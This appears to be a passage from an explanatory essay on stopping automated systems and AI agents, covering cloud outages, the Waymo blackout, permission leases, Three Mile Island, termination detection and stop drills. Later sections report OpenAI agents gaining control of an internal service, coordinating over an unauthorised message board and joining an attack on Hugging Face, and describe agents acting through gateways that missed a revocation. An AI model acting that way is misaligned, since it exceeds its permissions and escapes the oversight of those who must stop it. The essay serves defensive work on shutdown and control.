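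OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) gives the timeline of an outage caused by a new monitoring service. Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m., a minute after the installation, and by 3:16 engineers had identified the cause. They only had to remove the monitoring service, but the command had to go through the control plane, which the service had overwhelmed. The engineers shrank the clusters and blocked access to the control plane's administrative interface, which reduced the arrival rate, and added servers, which raised the service rate. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they had identified the cause. OpenAI had no break-glass access for this situation and promised to build it.

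On the morning of 12 June 2025, a change of policy data crashed Service Control, the program that checks customers' requests to Google Cloud, in regions around the world. Google had released the faulty code two weeks earlier, but no policy change had made it run until then (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025). Google already had a "red button" that could turn off the faulty part. According to the timeline quoted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025), engineers were at work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. Engineers therefore spent about 30 of the 40 minutes getting an existing switch ready and distributing it.

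Most Google Cloud regions recovered within two hours of the start of the outage, according to Google's preliminary report, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all went to the same database and overloaded it. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, calls this a classic example of saturation. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes, according to the full report as reposted by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer.

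The copies had no randomized backoff, a rule that makes each program wait a random time before trying again. Suppose 1,000 copies restart and the database can serve ten requests a second. If they all send requests at once, the last waits 100 seconds, and any that time out and retry lengthen the queue. If each first waits a random time of up to two minutes, about eight requests arrive a second and the database can keep up.

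| Time after the start | Google, 2019 | OpenAI, 2024 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert or first response | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Cause known | By 76 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Stop carried out | 76 minutes | 84 minutes, in the first cluster to recover | 40 minutes |
| Service restored | 4 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours 26 minutes | About 3 hours |

Detection was fast in all three outages. The accounts come from the companies themselves, and the stops differ too much for a strict comparison, but the OpenAI case is strong evidence that a quick diagnosis doesn't guarantee a quick stop. The 2025 switch was the fastest of the three, but even 40 minutes is nearly as long as Knight Capital took to lose $460 million.

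### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

The people involved in a stop can also be overloaded. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a vehicle also sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and it stays where it is until the assistant answers.

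Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that signals began failing at noon without causing notable trouble. But at about 5 p.m., it said, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

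Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so not all of them were waits for an assistant.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company would not disclose the number of assistants per vehicle, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A small excess of requests can create a long queue. In a hypothetical case, 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 vehicles are waiting, and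 the last will wait nearly four minutes.

A vehicle that waits in a junction also holds up others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. When this happens, assistants who answer requests in order of arrival can spend time on a vehicle that still has nowhere to go, while the one at the front of the jam waits for help.

Meanwhile, the city's own emergency staff had more calls to handle. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, records 3,978 calls to 911 dispatchers that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 per cent more than usual. Dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. Those calls took more than two and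 a half hours in total, most of it apparently spent on hold.

Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the hotline and texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a vehicle blocking a fire engine, the first of five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). His texts served as an improvised priority channel that depended on his having the right phone number. The city had also needed this channel in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

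Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. That seems right about the vehicles' caution, since they waited as Waymo had designed them to. But Waymo had also designed them to depend on a limited number of people, and it let that dependence grow with the fleet. The company acknowledges that it set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current size.

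If Waymo had suspended its service earlier, fewer vehicles would have become stuck, but the suspension would not have freed those already stuck. The city received the most reports about driverless vehicles between six and eight o'clock, after the suspension. Waymo let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would let a company answer requests faster, though it might need them only a few times a year. Waymo has reduced the number of requests. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so one decision replaces many confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark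 signals sets off an internal alert. I expect reducing requests to help more than adding staff, but a mistaken regional decision could affect every vehicle in the region at once.

California has since required companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

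Three days later, driverless vehicles stalled in the crowds at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and some vehicles took three to four hours to remove (CBS News, *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*). The two-minute limit covers the instruction to leave, but a vehicle in gridlock can't follow that instruction. In November, Waymo and the mayor announced a pause in rides ahead of a forecast storm (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Stopping early lets a company act while the roads are clear and its staff have time.

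### Stopping when no message arrives

A lease, or expiring permission, lets a holder stop a system without getting any message through to it. The program that pays invoices might use one as follows:

1. At 10:00:00 the control plane gives the program permission to make payments until 10:01:00.
2. Every 15 seconds, the program asks for a later expiry time.
3. The control plane agrees unless someone has ordered a stop.
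4. Before each payment, the program compares the expiry time with its own clock.
5. If the permission has expired, the program starts no more payments and goes into its safe state.

To stop the program, the accountant tells the control plane to refuse further renewals. If the network between the control plane and the program then fails, the program stops anyway. Even if the accountant can't reach the control plane, cutting its connection to the program will have the same effect. The program may keep acting for a while, but the designer can calculate the limit in advance:

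worst-case stop time = lease length + clock error + longest action already begun

The worst-case stopping time includes the full lease because the control plane may have renewed the permission just before the stop order. A slow clock can also keep the program running past the end of its lease, and a payment started at the last moment still has to finish. With a 60-second lease, a clock error of up to 2 seconds and payments that take up to 20 seconds, the program stops within 82 seconds. At four payments a minute of €4,200 each, that is about six payments, or €25,000.

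Load can break this guarantee in two ways. If a renewal gives the program "another 60 seconds" from receipt, and the message spends five minutes in a queue, the lease lasts five minutes too long. The renewal should therefore state when the lease expires. An overloaded computer may also freeze for several seconds between checking the lease and paying, so either the time allowed for the longest action has to include that delay, or the bank has to check the expiry time itself.

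A dead-man control applies the same principle to a human operator. On many lawn mowers, the user holds a bar against the handle. Letting go, as in a fall, releases a spring that stops the blade. Some trains have a pedal that the driver must keep pressed. Holding it down serves as the renewal, and releasing it for even a few seconds can apply the brakes.

Something other than a capable operator can keep such a control from triggering. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a train driver appears to have had a heart attack while the weight of his legs held the pedal down, and seven people died when the train derailed. Many railways now also require the driver to respond to a signal at intervals. Programs have a similar weakness. If one part of the payment program renews the lease automatically while another part pays the wrong suppliers, the renewals show only that the first part is working. The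 control plane should renew the lease only after a relevant check, such as whether recent payments match approved invoices.

### When halting is itself dangerous

The main reason to have a system halt when its lease renewals stop arriving is that an emergency can block both renewals and stop commands. While messages get through, a holder can stop a system whether it runs on a lease or waits for a stop command. If messages fail, the system waiting for a command keeps acting and nobody can reach it, while the one with a lease halts by a known time. Silence is also weak evidence that something is wrong, and for a program that pays invoices, a needless halt does little harm.

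But a network fault would then halt everything that depends on the lease, including systems that were working properly. Something similar happened in OpenAI's outage. Computers kept copies of the addresses they used to find one another, and as these copies expired over about 20 minutes, services that had been running without the control plane failed. In 2019, Google's network withdrew its routes after a few minutes without its control software. Google's remedy was to let the network run longer without that software.

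In San Francisco, halting put people in danger. At 5:14 p.m. on the day of the blackout, dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma Street, where a stationary Waymo vehicle blocked its way. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The vehicle was not strictly on a lease, but Waymo had likewise designed it to stay put when it got no answer. A stationary vehicle can't run anyone over, but the middle of a street is not a safe place for it to stop when an ambulance has to pass.

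The objection is a reason to choose carefully what happens when the lease expires, not to let permissions last forever. An invoice program can simply halt. A network can keep its last good routes and refuse changes until its control software returns. A driverless vehicle could lose its permission to take new passengers but keep the ability to clear a junction and park out of the way. That ability must not depend on a remote assistant, because the vehicle would need help when nobody is available to give it.

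A longer lease causes fewer needless halts but can let a faulty program run longer. Suppose the connection to the control plane fails 50 times a year, with 45 failures lasting less than a minute, four lasting between one and ten minutes, and one lasting longer. Lengthening the lease from one minute to ten would reduce needless halts from about five a year to about one, but could let a faulty program run for nine more minutes. A company can use both, with a one-minute lease for making payments and a ten-minute lease for reading invoices. A second, independent route for renewals would prevent some of the needless halts without lengthening either lease. When the connection returns, each program should wait for a random interval before requesting renewal, or they will all send requests at once and overload the control plane again.

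## Confirming that the system has stopped

If the control plane does not renew the payment program's lease, the accountant can calculate that the program should stop within 82 seconds. She still has to check that it did, because a second copy may be running on a computer she has forgotten, or the program's clock may be less accurate than its designer allowed for. Verification means getting evidence of the system's state from a source other than the stop command or the system itself. The bank's list of transfers would count, because the bank compiles it from the money that moves.

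An acknowledgement is a reply confirming that someone or something has received or accepted a command, such as the word "Paused" on the accountant's screen. It is useful mainly because its absence is an early sign that the command got lost. But an acknowledgement shows only that the command was received or accepted, so the system may still be acting.

### The light at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The emergency stop had worked, but the fuel went on producing heat and still needed cooling water. The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck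 open and cooling water drained out through it.

During the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators believed that a valve had closed because a control room light indicated that it had. *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the accident, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators' error lasted two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 120,000 litres of water escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system held, and much of the core was later damaged.

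Other instruments could have revealed the open valve. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). The shift supervisor, who remembered a reading of around 230°F, thought the pipe was still cooling after the valve had briefly opened. A slight leak in one of the valves also usually kept the pipe close to 200°F, so the operators had learned to disregard a measurement that would have shown that the light was misleading. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. Four minutes later, a disc burst on the tank that collected the escaping water.

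The operators could also have closed the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe. This would have stopped the leak whether or not they understood it, and a recovery in pressure would have shown them that the relief valve had been open. When they did close it at 6:22, the pressure began to rise. One operator testified that they tried it because they could think of nothing else to do, although he also said that a supervisor coming on shift had suggested it.

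The light was only one of the causes. The commission found that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not cut back the emergency cooling pumps, which they did because a gauge reading led them to think the reactor held too much water.

### How far a stop order has got

Computer systems can produce the same misleading signal at several points between a stop order and its effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the withdrawal of an agent's permission into six stages:

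1. The server that issued the permission records its withdrawal.
2. That server queues a notice for the other servers.
3. A receiving server replies that it has the notice.
4. The receiving server checks the notice and saves it.
5. Every gateway, a program that passes the agent's requests to a tool, starts refusing them and confirms this.
6. During a fixed period of observation, no forbidden action takes effect through any gateway.

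In their main experiment, two receiving servers each controlled four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one server and its gateways and left everything else working. That server still confirmed that it had received and saved the notice, so the first four stages looked complete. The researchers then sent 225 requests, 112 of them through the four gateways that had not received the notice. All 112 took effect, and none of the others did. The researchers counted them by checking the files and the database directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

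The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of 16 computers. The proportion, about half, follows from how the researchers divided the requests between gateways, so it does not indicate how often such faults happen. But the records of the first four stages were the same whether the stop worked or failed, so nobody could have told from them which had happened.

Confirmation from every gateway is better evidence than a saved notice, but an action may still have got through before the last gateway confirmed. Liu and colleagues applied different rules to eight test cases, only one of which was a complete stop. A rule that accepted a saved notice wrongly classified the other seven as complete. A rule that required confirmation from every gateway was wrong in five cases, and one that required all six stages was correct in all eight. The researchers wrote both the cases and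 the last rule, so a perfect score was to be expected.

### What "stopped" has to mean

A system is quiescent when it meets four conditions:

1. Nothing is running. The payment program is not in the middle of a transfer.
2. Nothing is queued. The thirty approved payments have left the queue, because someone has paid or withdrawn them.
3. Nothing is able to start. Someone has cancelled the retry due at 10:15, and no supervisor program will restart the agent.
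4. No valid permission is left. The bank no longer accepts the credential, or any other credential that someone obtained with it.

An idle system may meet only the first two. At 10:14 the payment program might have nothing to do, but the retry would run a minute later. Stopping an agent can also start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first, or have a trusted replacement take over the signal if the service must continue.

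Proof that the agent's process has ended, or that the login server has cancelled a credential, covers only part of this list. Even after all activity has stopped, the supplier still has the duplicate payment of 4,200 euros.

### Three idle machines and one message

Even the first two conditions are hard to check when the work is spread over several machines. Suppose machine A reads invoices, machine B prepares payments and machine C sends them to the bank. The accountant checks each machine in turn.

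1. At 10:20:00 she checks C, which is idle.
2. At 10:20:01 B finishes preparing a payment and sends it to C. The message takes five seconds to arrive.
3. At 10:20:02 she checks B, which is now idle.
4. At 10:20:04 she checks A, which is also idle.
5. At 10:20:06 C receives the payment and sends it to the bank.

Every answer she got was true. Checking all three machines at once would not have helped, because at 10:20:04 they were all idle and the unfinished work was in the network between them.

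Computer scientists call the problem of establishing that such work has ended termination detection. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980 for work that starts on one machine and spreads to others through messages. It has four rules:

1. Each machine counts the messages it has sent for which it has not yet had a receipt.
2. A machine that isn't taking part joins when a message arrives, and holds back the receipt for that message. It sends receipts for any later messages at once.
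3. When the machine is idle and its own count is zero, it sends the receipt it held back and leaves.
4. When the machine that started the work is idle and its count is zero, all the work has ended.

In the example, A gives B a job, so A's count is one. B sends the payment to C, so B's count is one too. While the payment is travelling, B is idle but cannot send A its receipt, so A cannot declare the work finished. C sends its receipt to B only after dealing with the payment. B then sends its receipt to A, and A's count falls to zero. The method works because the sender of a travelling message always has a count above zero, which keeps the count of every machine between it and the starting machine above zero too.

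The machines have to follow these rules from the beginning, because nobody can reconstruct the counts during an emergency. Each message also needs a receipt, which doubles the number of messages. If a machine crashes or a receipt gets lost, A may never declare that the system has stopped, but that is much safer than declaring it while the system is still running.

The rules also assume that an idle machine becomes active only when a message arrives. But a retry timer can activate it without a message, and a valid credential lets someone start new work after the old work has ended. Termination detection therefore covers running work and work passed between machines, but not all four conditions for quiescence. Zhu and Wang borrow the idea of accounting for every message, but their method also needs its fences.

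### How long silence has to last

The simplest check is to watch for unwanted actions and see whether they have stopped. If a system that is still running produces them at random at an average rate r, the chance of seeing none for a time t is

e<sup>−rt</sup>

For 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to fall to 5 per cent, which happens when t is about 3/r. The wait is 1.5 minutes at two unwanted payments a minute and three hours at one an hour. For 99 per cent confidence, the waits are 2.3 minutes and 4.6 hours. If the bank's list is five minutes behind, the accountant has to add five minutes to each wait.

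"95 per cent confidence" means that a system still running would stay silent this long only one time in 20. This is different from the chance that the system has stopped, which also depends on how reliable the stop is. If one stop in ten fails, the chance that the system is still running after this much silence is about 0.6 per cent. If half of all stops fail, it is nearly 5 per cent.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that each action is independent of the others, which is not true when actions come in bursts. A program that sends 20 payments together every ten minutes also averages two a minute, but someone who starts watching at a random moment has an 85 per cent chance of seeing none for 1.5 minutes. Silence is even more misleading when actions are scheduled for later. The transfer file at the accountant's bank will produce no payments before noon, so two hours of silence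 before then are no evidence that anyone has recalled it.

Another test by Liu and colleagues shows how far agents can depart from the formula. In 20 runs, the withdrawal of an agent's permission reached the receiving servers but not the gateways. The agent still made 145 changes to files and databases, an average of about seven a run. If the changes had occurred at random at that rate, fewer than one run in 1,000 would have had none, but four of the 20 did. In two of these the agent made no more requests, and in the other two its requests changed nothing. In all four, anyone watching only for changes would have concluded that the stop had worked.

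In another 20 runs, the withdrawal did reach the gateways. The agent made 31 more requests, and the gateways refused them all. Refused requests are better evidence that the stop worked than an absence of requests, because they show that something tried to act and could not.

### Checks from outside

A company can send a test request itself instead of waiting for the agent to try something, and combine the result with evidence from other sources.

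| Check | Payments or trading system | Agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused test request | Try to send one cent to another of the company's own accounts with the cancelled credential | Ask each tool for something harmless with the agent's old credentials | Routes that nobody tests |
| Outside ledger | The bank's list of transfers, or the exchange's list of orders and trades | Logs kept by the e-mail provider, database or cloud company | Actions accepted but not yet listed |
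| Network records | Connections from the payment program to the bank | Connections from the agent's computers to its model and tools | Work that another company already holds |
| Count of open work | Payments or orders approved but not yet completed or withdrawn | Helpers, scheduled tasks and unfinished jobs | Work that nobody recorded |

Test requests have to cover every route the system could use. In the experiment, four of the eight gateways were still open, but a single test sent to a random gateway would have been refused half the time. Two tests sent to different random gateways would both have been refused about 21 per cent of the time. The tester also has to check why a request was refused. If the bank rejects the one-cent payment because its own system is down, the credential may still be valid.

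Counting the open work requires accounting for every item. Suppose the company approved 100 payments that morning. The bank lists 57 as paid and has 12 in the file for noon, 30 are in the queue, and one is waiting for its retry, so all 100 are accounted for. If the bank listed only 56 as paid, one payment would be missing, and the accountant would have to find it before she could call the system stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends that an agent's environment keep records of all the work the agent starts, delegates or schedules, and prevent the agent from altering those records.

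It helps to write the check down before it is needed. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check for deciding whether an agent has completed a task. Someone specifies a condition in advance, and a program checks the live back end for it, outside the agent's session, until a deadline. A missed deadline stays on record even if the condition is met later. A company could use the same design to confirm a stop, with a condition such as "the bank has accepted no payment under this credential since 10:12".

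Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, concerns the permanent shutdown of AI agents. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the method sorts evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, then checks whether it meets a specification set in advance. Commitments are an important addition to the conditions for quiescence, because a company may still owe what its agent promised. But the method only assesses evidence that others submit, so its conclusions can be no more reliable than that evidence. It does not stop the agent itself. Zhu and Wang cite no measurements of how often its conclusions are correct.

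Because the evidence is sometimes inconclusive, Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: the system is quiescent, it is not quiescent, or nobody can tell. Running out of time never changes "nobody can tell" to "quiescent". They prove that some uncertainty is unavoidable. If an outside service doesn't reveal its pending work and can't be made to refuse it, it looks the same whether or not it is holding a delayed action, so no check from outside can be both reliable and complete.

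In local tests, the checking program handled both cases with missing evidence correctly and rejected 44 records that the testers had deliberately falsified. When nobody can tell whether the system has stopped, the holder should treat it as still running and consider a broader stop. At Three Mile Island, operators who knew what the valve's indicator light measured would have had to treat the valve's position as unknown, and closing the block valve would have been the obvious precaution.

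### Before anyone restarts it

According to a Gulf News commentary on AI kill switches, a company that restarts a system before checking unfinished transactions, records and scheduled work may let unresolved problems continue. Whoever approves the restart needs to know what caused the emergency and which actions took effect, and to make sure that staff have preserved the records.

If nobody has found the cause of a fault, the restarted system may repeat it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after its agents had gained control of an internal service, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Other organisations' systems may have the same fault. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as the one at Three Mile Island. Operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident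 had no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated it, but according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, neither told other plants how their operators should respond. The Three Mile Island accident happened 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident.

Finding the cause of a fault may take weeks, and a company can't always wait that long. In that case, it could restart only the parts that the fault can't affect, or have a person approve each action.

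**Completed effects.** Before the invoice agent runs again, someone has to compare its list of unpaid invoices with the bank's list of transfers, or the agent may pay some suppliers twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not show that an action is still authorized, because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded. The company must also honour or renegotiate any agreements the agent made. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) states the rule that withdrawing an agent's authority prevents new uses of it but does not cancel a purchase or promise that someone has already accepted.

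Investigators need to know what the system did before and during the stop, and a restart can overwrite the evidence. At Three Mile Island, the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind and then jammed, and some of the information was lost. Much of the useful data came from a temporary recorder that the manufacturer had installed when the plant started up and never removed. For a computer system, staff should copy the logs and, if they can, the contents of memory, which are lost when the power goes off. They should not delay an urgent stop to do this.

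The company should decide in advance who may release the stop, as Gulf News recommends. It notes that technical staff may know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk staff know what an interruption could affect. For the invoice agent, an engineer could confirm that the fault is gone and the accountant that the payments balance. The agent would stay off until both had signed, and the person who ordered the stop should not have to prove that it was necessary. Similarly, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

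The company should also give the agent a new credential and leave the old one cancelled. Zhu and Wang's method likewise lets work resume only under a new grant. If the company reinstated the old credential, a forgotten job that still had a copy could start paying suppliers again.

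## Testing a stop before it is needed

Before the company gives the invoice agent its new credential, it should check that it can stop the agent again. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary advice for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents. They recommend testing the controls before deploying an agent and confirming that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting one, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

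An emergency stop can break without anyone noticing because it is rarely used. Suppliers complain within days if the payment program fails, but if the colleague who can cancel the bank credential changes jobs, or the hardware key in the safe expires, work goes on as usual until someone needs the stop. Knight Capital went seven years without discovering that Power Peg could no longer stop itself. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies how long they would need to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

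### How often to test

Engineers estimate the chance that a stop will not work when someone needs it as

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the number of failures a year that nobody would notice without a test, and T is the number of years between tests. A fault can appear at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. If an emergency login breaks once a year and is tested every 90 days, each fault lasts 45 days on average before a test reveals it.

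Suppose a stop develops an average of 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years. If it is tested yearly, its average probability of failing in an emergency is about 0.05, or one in 20. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.004, or one in 240. These figures use an approximation that works when the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests is small. The exact figure for yearly tests is 0.048. At the same failure rate, a stop that nobody has tried for seven years is about as likely to be broken as to work.

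All of this assumes that a test finds every fault and that someone repairs it at once. But a company might test only whether the Pause button changes the agent's setting, and miss that the key in the safe has expired. The table shows what happens if a monthly partial test finds 80 per cent of faults and only a full drill finds the rest.

| Tests | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
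| Full drill every year | 0.05 |
| Full drill every month | 0.004 |
| Partial test every month, full drill every five years | 0.053 |
| Partial test every month, full drill every year | 0.013 |

Monthly partial tests with a full drill every five years leave the stop slightly less reliable than yearly full drills would. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the partial test cannot find, so running it weekly would hardly help.

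Many faults come with a software update, a new login rule or a resignation, so a company that tests after each of these changes will find them sooner than one that waits for the next scheduled test.

### Five steps in a row

A stop succeeds only if all five steps do, from detecting the trigger to verifying the halt. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that they all work is

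0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The stop therefore fails in nearly one emergency out of four, even though each step looks reliable by itself. Making one step perfect would raise the chance of success only to 81 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each step would have to work about 99 per cent of the time. Adding a second, completely separate route through all five steps would also raise the chance of success to about 95 per cent, because both routes would fail only about 5 per cent of the time.

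These figures can be far too high if one cause makes several steps fail together. Suppose the company measured each 95 per cent on quiet days, and one emergency in ten takes down the network that carries the alert, the login and the stop command. With one route, the chance of a successful stop falls from 77 to 70 per cent. With two routes that use the same network, it falls from 95 to 85 per cent, so failures nearly triple.

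If the 95 per cent for each step already includes the bad days, a single route could succeed up to 95 per cent of the time, just as the chance of reaching all three holders rose when their absences coincided. The company can't find out which case it is in by testing each step separately. Someone has to attempt all five steps together, in conditions like those of an emergency.

### What twenty successful drills show

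Suppose the company runs 20 drills and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)<sup>20</sup>

A stop that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of working in 20 drills in a row. If a company's stop has worked in all 20 drills, the company can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but the stop might still fail in one emergency out of seven. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 drills without a failure, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299.

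At one drill a month, 59 drills take almost five years. By then the company will probably have changed its software and some of its staff, so the early drills will have tested a different stop. The company can repeat the parts that take little effort much more often. For example, a program could try every night to pay one cent with a cancelled test credential, which would add up to 299 attempts in ten months. If the bank refused them all, that would be good evidence that it refuses cancelled credentials, but it wouldn't show whether anyone answers the phone.

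The calculation also applies only to the conditions of the drills. Twenty successes on weekday mornings are weak evidence that the stop would work at three on a Sunday morning with the login page down. If one of the 20 drills fails, the limit rises from 14 to about 22 per cent, but the company can learn from the failure what to repair, and the count starts again after the repair.

### A drill for the invoice agent

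A full drill for the invoice agent should combine several difficulties, because real emergencies do. Two employees act as controllers. They tell only the finance director and the bank about the drill, and they set up a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. Every dummy invoice is for one cent, so a payment that gets through costs almost nothing.

1. The controllers choose the last working day of the month, when the agent handles the most invoices, and announce nothing.
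2. They have the agent pay one dummy invoice twice. They also leave one dummy payment in the queue, one waiting for a retry 20 minutes later, and one in the file that the bank will execute at noon.
3. They block the normal logins of everyone taking part, but keep a working login themselves so that they can end the drill if a real emergency begins.
4. They tell the accountant, who would normally order the stop, to put her phone away and speak to nobody.
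5. They judge the result by the bank's list of transfers.

The last rule follows advice in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, where an executive at the security firm Mitiga writes that an agent's account of itself is only a claim.

Timing starts when the duplicate payment appears in the company's bank account. The total time allowed is still 20 minutes, and the limits below are invented to fit within it.

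| Step | The step ends when | Limit | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone present who may stop the agent acknowledges the alert | 4 minutes | The alert reaches only the accountant |
| Decide | That person decides to stop the agent | 2 minutes | They wait for the accountant, or for an explanation of the fault |
| Authenticate | The emergency login accepts them | 5 minutes | They can't open the safe, or the key or the account no longer works |
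| Invoke | They send the order to cancel the payment credential | 1 minute | They only press Pause |
| Take effect | The bank refuses a payment made with that credential | 2 minutes | The bank accepts a dummy payment after this point |
| Verify | The bank's list and the queue account for every dummy payment | 3 minutes | They rely on the word "Paused", or leave a payment unexplained |

The limits add up to 17 minutes, which leaves three minutes for a second attempt. The file at the bank has its own deadline, so the drill also fails if the bank executes the dummy transfer at noon. The controllers should also record whether wages or other unrelated payments stopped, and whether staff managed to pay an urgent invoice by hand.

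Suppose a colleague acknowledges the alert after three minutes and decides to stop the agent two minutes later. Only the accountant knows the safe's combination, so the colleague has to find a written copy, and authentication takes 11 minutes. The order takes one minute to send and two to take effect, so the credential stops working at minute 19, just before the retry. Although the retry fails as intended, the drill does not pass, because authentication took six minutes too long and left no time for checking or a second attempt. Someone who looked only at the bank's list would miss this, but recording the time of every step reveals it. Those times also show when a stop is gradually getting slower while still meeting its deadline.

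### When several agents have to stop together

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before giving AI agents access to real systems. In the drill, an organisation tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity.

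The stand-down drill begins with the order to stop, so it doesn't test whether people can notice the danger, reach someone with authority and get that person logged in. A company could pass it and still be unable to stop its agent when the accountant is away. A drill held only before deployment also can't find faults that appear later.

Unlike the invoice drill, the proposal requires testing the agents while they work as a team. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Stopping one agent in a test would have shown very little about stopping that group. The accountant's company should therefore run the drill while the payroll agent and the shared currency converter are also busy, and check that neither continues the invoice agent's work.

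In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill closer to the one for invoices. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a notice waiting to go to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped and whether the credentials still work. Tsipursky also wants an outside evaluator to confirm that access has ended, since the service provider may report that everything is fine.

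### What trading firms have to test

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their stops. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

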